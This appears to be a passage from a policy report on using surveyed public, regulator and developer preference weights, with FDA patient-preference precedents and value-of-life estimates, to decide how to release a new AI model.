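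Deliberation before the choice is meant to help people who have no settled view. Respondents might read opposing arguments, question experts and discuss the subject in small groups. This could improve their understanding of a 5 in 1,000 risk, but it also gives more influence to whoever selects the experts, and confident participants may sway the rest. To measure the effect, the agency should recruit everyone first, randomly choose who deliberates, and give both groups the same tasks. If the deliberating group reacts more strongly to the size of the risk in the scope test, deliberation has helped with a known fault. It would be much harder to judge whether a change in the average acceptable delay was an improvement.

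### Answers from language models

Some respondents to an online survey may let a language model answer for them, and a fraudster can use one to complete hundreds of questionnaires for the payment. Choice tasks are easy to answer this way because each answer is a single click. Language models can also pass an attention check that tells people to tick two particular boxes, because they can follow written instructions.

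A program that always picks the lower risk would inflate the estimated acceptable delay, just as respondents who refuse to trade do. If it replaced those respondents in the earlier example and supplied 10% of the answers, the estimated trade-off would be nearly five months instead of four. The program would also answer repeated tasks identically, so the survey would look more reliable and the usual correction for inconsistent answers would be too small.

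Better recruitment is a stronger defence than cleverer questions. The Swiss researchers recruited a random sample of citizens by telephone, which makes mass fraud difficult, although a genuine respondent could still ask a chatbot for help. The agency could also interview a smaller sample in person and compare the two groups' trade-offs. It can check the identities of regulators and developers, but interviewing them about swing weights is still safer than using an unsupervised web form. A developer's employee filling in the form might ask her own company's model how to regulate that company, and her answers would then be particularly poor evidence of independent preferences.

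Researchers could replace respondents with a model asked to answer as, for example, a 45-year-old nurse in Leeds. Such answers cost little, but collecting more of them doesn't correct a systematic error. If the simulated share in favour of a release is wrong by 5 percentage points, it will still be wrong by 5 points after a million answers, which is the typical random error of a survey of 100 people. The agency can't measure this error without asking real people, and an error that is small for familiar topics may be large for a new one such as release delays.

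Even a perfect simulation of survey answers would reproduce their hypothetical bias. A simulation that matches a nurse's stated choices also copies any she made to look responsible. Simulated respondents are more useful before the survey, when the agency can use them to find confusing instructions or test its analysis code. It could also use them for the first guesses of coefficients that an efficient design requires, since a bad guess makes the estimates somewhat less precise but does not determine the result.

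## From preference weights to a release decision

Suppose the agency trusts its coefficients enough to apply them to a model that a developer has just finished. It still needs testers and other experts to forecast the model's risk and the time it would save.

### Multiplying forecasts by weights

The agency compares three ways of releasing the model. For each option $o$, it multiplies the forecast $x_{ko}$ for each criterion $k$ by the public's coefficient $\beta_k$ and adds up the results:

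$$V_o = \sum_k \beta_k x_{ko}$$

The table gives invented forecasts, with their contributions to $V$ in brackets.

| Criterion | General release now | Vetted release now | Tested release in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a severe attack | 5 in 1,000 (−1.0) | 2 in 1,000 (−0.4) | 2 in 1,000 (−0.4) |
| Delay | none (0) | none (0) | 6 months (−0.3) |
| Testing | developer only (0) | developer only (0) | independent (+0.6) |
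| Access | general (0) | vetted (+0.3) | general (0) |
| Time saved per week | 4 hours (+0.4) | 2 hours (+0.2) | 4 hours (+0.4) |
| Total | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The tested release wins. It also beats withholding the model, which has a utility of 0 in this example.

Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018), in *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, did the same calculation for epilepsy drugs. They applied preference weights from discrete choice experiments to clinical trial data, estimated each drug's expected utility, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the clinical evidence alone. Drug trials supply observed rates of benefit and harm, but most of these numbers for a new AI model are based on someone's judgement.

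Forecasts usually come as a range. If utility is linear, the agency can use the average, so a forecaster who thinks risks of 1 and 5 in 1,000 are equally likely can enter 3 in 1,000. If utility is not linear, using the average gives the wrong answer. In the earlier example, the first six months of delay produced a loss of 0.10 and the next six added 0.50. If the delay is equally likely to be zero or 12 months, the expected loss is 0.30, but entering the average delay of six months gives a loss of only 0.10.

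### Disagreement about the facts

In a sensitivity analysis, the tested release loses to the vetted one if the coefficient for testing is below 0.40 instead of 0.60. That could easily happen if a third of the coefficient came from respondents inferring that testing reduces risk. The tested release also loses if its risk exceeds the vetted release's by more than 1 in 1,000. If both risks rise together, withholding the model becomes the best option above 3.5 in 1,000.

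Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of the tested release at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 5 in 1,000. The release's utility is 0.5 under the first forecast and −0.3 under the second, and the difference of 0.8 is equivalent to 16 months of delay. If both forecasters assign the same risk to the vetted release, the first would release the model after testing and the second would withhold it, even though they use the same preference weights. By comparison, for someone who minds attacks twice as much, the risk coefficient doubles, which lowers the utility of the tested release by 0.4 at the original forecast of 2 in 1,000. That is half the difference between the two forecasters.

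The agency can also vary all the uncertain inputs at once. Suppose the tested release leads the vetted one by 0.2, with a standard error of 0.15 from sampling. If the errors are normal, the tested release scores higher in about 91% of simulated draws. If the difference in risk between the two releases is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2 in 1,000, the figure falls to 68%. Surveying the whole country would raise it only to 69%, so the agency's money would be better spent on testing the model.

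Real forecasts may lie far outside the survey's range. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the judgements of 272 experts, who on average gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations took no further precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. These figures cover AI as a whole, so the agency can't use them as risk estimates for one model. But an expert who holds such views may well put the risk from a single release above 10 in 1,000, the highest risk that respondents saw, and the survey provides no reliable evidence about preferences at that level.

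### Combining the groups

So far the calculation has used only the public's weights. Suppose regulators' coefficients are all twice as large, as before, and developers have coefficients of −0.20 for each 1-in-1,000 of risk, −0.20 for each month of delay, 0.40 for independent testing, 0.10 for vetted access and 0.15 for each hour saved. With the original forecasts, the totals are:

| Option | Public | Regulators | Developers |
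|---|---|---|---|
| General release now | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Vetted release now | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Tested release in six months | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

All three groups prefer the vetted release to an immediate general release, so the agency can reject the immediate general release without deciding how much weight to give each group's preferences.

Choosing between the other two options is harder. They tie at 0.1 in a simple average of the three groups' totals. But if regulators had answered only as consistently as the public, their totals would be half as large and the vetted release would win. The result therefore depends on how carefully regulators read the questions, which is a poor basis for policy.

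Converting the totals into a common unit removes the effect of consistency, but the result can then depend on which unit is chosen. Suppose only the public and developers are counted, with equal weight. Measured in months of delay, the public prefers the tested release by 4 months and developers prefer the vetted one by 3, so the tested release wins. Measured in risk, the same preferences are 1 in 1,000 for the public and 3 in 1,000 for developers, so the vetted release wins. Developers' preference looks small in months because they mind each month of delay so much.

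A person's choices show how they trade months of delay against risk, but not whether a month of delay is as bad for a developer as for a nurse. Any average across people requires this comparison, which the agency has to defend on ethical grounds.

Voting avoids the comparison, since each person only ranks the options. But majorities can go round in a circle. Imagine three equally large groups of voters:

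- The first cares about speed and ranks the general release now first, the vetted release second and the tested release last.
- The second is cautious and ranks the vetted release first, the tested release second and the general release now last.
- The third dislikes restricted access and ranks the tested release first, the general release now second and the vetted release last.

Two-thirds of stakeholders prefer immediate general release to vetted release, two-thirds prefer vetted release to tested release, and two-thirds prefer tested release to immediate general release. If the agency holds a vote between two of these options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third will win.

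Someone also has to decide how much each group counts. If the agency pools the answers of 1,000 members of the public, 60 regulators and 30 developers, the public makes up 92% of the sample, and the regulators and developers have little effect on the result. If each group counts equally, one developer counts as much as 33 members of the public. The experts in MIT's study judged that users and the public are the most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers and governance bodies are the most responsible for dealing with them. That is a reason to give the public's values a large weight. Developers' expertise is a reason to ask them about the forecasts, but not to give their values extra weight.

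Pooling produces a single answer but hides all these decisions in one number. Reporting each group separately shows the minister who would object and leaves the judgement to her. Looking for an option that wins under every group's weights requires no comparison between people, but there may be no such option. Requiring one would also give each group a veto, and therefore a reason to exaggerate.

The agency could use the test to eliminate options, then report each group's results separately, along with the weight at which the answer changes. Between the public and developers, the tested release wins if the public's weight is more than 43% when preferences are measured in months, or more than 75% when they are measured in risk. The agency should also run the test on groups within the public, because an average for the whole public would hide the 40% of people who welcomed delay in the earlier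 example.

### Hard limits and trade-offs

The public's coefficients imply that saving two hours of working time a week offsets an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of a severe attack. Many people would reject that exchange on principle and prefer a hard limit, a level of risk above which no benefit can justify a release. Safety standards often set such limits. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that no single failure shall cause loss of life, regardless of how useful the product is. MIT notes that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

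Trade-offs are hardest to defend to people who were not surveyed. An attack could harm foreigners, children and people not yet born. None of them accepted the risk, and many would get none of the saved hours. The calculation counts their losses only to the extent that respondents care about these people.

Defenders of trade-offs can reply that a limit chosen by the same adults also leaves out the preferences of people in other countries. Those outsiders can also lose from too much caution, for example if foreign hospitals would have used the model to find flaws in their software. This reply is fair for outsiders who would share the benefits, but not for those who would bear only the risk. A strict limit offers them some protection that a domestic survey can't.

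A limit also keeps forecasts of the benefits out of the decision. Those forecasts often come from the developer, who gains from a release. But the decision then depends entirely on the forecast of risk. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, a developer whose model has an estimated risk of 1.1 in 1,000 has a strong reason to look for an estimate of 0.9 in 1,000, and no tester can reliably tell the two apart. Schuett and colleagues' experts were neutral about automatic limits for much the same reason.

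The most basic objection to a fixed risk limit is that choosing one is itself a trade-off. A limit of zero would forbid every release, so anyone who sets a higher limit accepts some risk in return for some benefit, even if they don't state the benefit. Under the public's coefficients, the utility of the tested release falls to zero at a risk of 3.5 in 1,000 if the model saves four hours a week, but at 2 in 1,000 if it saves only one. A fixed limit will therefore be too strict for some models or too lenient for others.

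Supporters of limits can accept this and still prefer a fixed number, because an agency that must recalculate for every model will face pressure to find large benefits. A sensible compromise is to set the limit first, with outsiders in mind, and use preference weights only to choose among the options below it. The limit should also cover total risk over a year, because ten separate releases with a risk of 1 in 1,000 each add up to a risk of about 1%.

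### Weight-loss devices at the FDA

The most developed precedent comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve high-risk medical devices before companies can sell them. For an FDA-sponsored study, Ho and co-authors (2015) ran a discrete choice experiment with 540 American adults with a body mass index of 30 or more. Respondents weighed the effectiveness, safety and other features of hypothetical weight-loss devices.

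*Patients at the center of regulatory decisions* (2013), a conference abstract about the work, reports that the data passed tests of validity, including a test of whether respondents reacted to the absolute level of risk. The researchers then built a spreadsheet for regulators. It calculates the smallest weight loss that patients would accept given a device's risks, with a confidence interval, and the highest risk of death they would tolerate for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to lose about 10% of body weight for five years.

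The first test was the Maestro system, an implant that blocks signals in the vagus nerve to reduce appetite. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, a copy of the FDA's summary of the evidence, describes a trial that assigned 162 people the device and 77 a sham version. After a year, the device group had lost 24.4% of their excess weight and the sham group 15.9%. The difference of 8.5 percentage points fell short of the company's target of at least 10, and the device also missed the targets for the share of patients who lost a given amount. It met its safety goal. Serious problems related to the device, its implantation or the therapy affected 3.7% of the device group, and nobody died.

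After seeing 18 months of data, an advisory panel nevertheless found that the benefits outweighed the risks for the intended patients. The FDA approved the device in January 2015. According to Drug Discovery and Development, the agency considered the trial, the panel's advice and the survey, which showed that a group of patients would accept the risks for the expected weight loss. *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, from RTI, the research institute that helped run the study, calls this the first time the FDA considered evidence on patient preferences in approving a device.

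Here too, the forecasts were less certain than the preferences. Excess weight made up roughly 39% of participants' body weight, so the device group's loss works out to about 9.5% of body weight, close to the 10% in the spreadsheet's example. But the sham group lost about 6%, so the device itself added only about 3 percentage points. An analyst who entered the total loss could reach a different conclusion from one who entered the device's contribution. None of the 157 people who received the active device died, but the true risk of death could still have been almost 2%, about 200 times the level in the example.

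The FDA has since used preference studies more widely, though they remain voluntary. The FDA's *Patient Preference Information* (2016) advised companies that such studies are most useful when no treatment is clearly best for everyone, when the evidence is uncertain, or when patients disagree with one another or with doctors. It left the standards for approval unchanged. By early 2020, preference information had contributed to five completed decisions on marketing devices, according to *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process*. In one case, described in the FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making*, a study found that some patients would accept the risks of doing dialysis at home alone, which informed the agency's decision to expand the approved uses of a dialysis machine. In March 2026 the agency replaced its guidance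 with *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, which extends the approach from approval to other stages, including early trials and enforcement.

An AI agency could copy much of this, especially the spreadsheet and the early agreement on what to measure, but not the way the FDA uses differences between patients. The FDA can approve a device because a minority of risk-tolerant patients want it, and everyone else can decline the operation. But if an agency approves an AI model because a minority would accept its risks, everyone else bears those risks too.

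### A price from the official value of life

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. It bases the estimate on the value US government agencies place on a life when they assess safety rules, around $10 million, and doesn't ask anyone about AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output (GDP) per person of about $85,000.

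In his model, people spend a share $s$ of their income on reducing the risk and consume the rest. At the best level of spending,

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

where $\eta$ is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, $\delta$ is the risk, and $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life in years of average consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so about 1.8% of GDP would be worth spending.

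In Jones's full calculation, the best level of spending is higher, at 15.8% of GDP a year. He assumes a 1% risk, realised after ten years, half of which spending could remove, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level to 29.5%. Halving the initial risk instead lowers it to 8.3%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the simulations, usually because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Across all the simulations, the value of life varied only threefold, while the risk ranged from zero to 2%. As in the agency's calculation, the answer depends heavily on facts that a preference survey can't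 provide.

The method is inexpensive and treats AI like other dangers that governments regulate. However, it assumes that, apart from any value they place on future generations, people mind a 1% chance of their own death exactly as much as a 1% chance that everyone dies. It also can't put a monetary value on independent testing or restricted access.

An agency could still use official values to check its survey. Suppose the severe attack in the scenario kills 10,000 people. At $10 million a life, removing a 1-in-1,000 chance of the attack is worth $100 million. Suppose also that 50 million office workers work 50 weeks a year and their time is worth $40 an hour. Saving each of them one hour a week is worth $100 billion a year, 1,000 times as much as the cut in risk. But by the public's coefficients, the hour is worth only half as much as the cut in risk. The two methods would agree only if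 the attack killed 20 million people.

If a real survey produced such a gap, respondents might fear consequences beyond the deaths, such as panic or war, which the official value leaves out. Or they might have hardly noticed how small 1 in 1,000 is, in which case the official value would be the better guide. A scope test would help the agency tell which explanation is right.

### Use in AI release decisions

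A limited search found no AI developer or regulator that has used elicited preference weights in a release decision. In their public explanations of the 2026 cases, Anthropic and OpenAI relied on their own assessments of benefits and harms. A company may have surveyed stakeholders privately, but outsiders could not then check the weights or how the company used them.

In MIT's study, experts estimated how likely and how severe various harms would be, which comes closer to the other half of the calculation. The experts included AI safety specialists at the British and Korean safety institutes and policymakers from national governments. They were not asked how much delay or lost benefit they would accept to avoid those harms.
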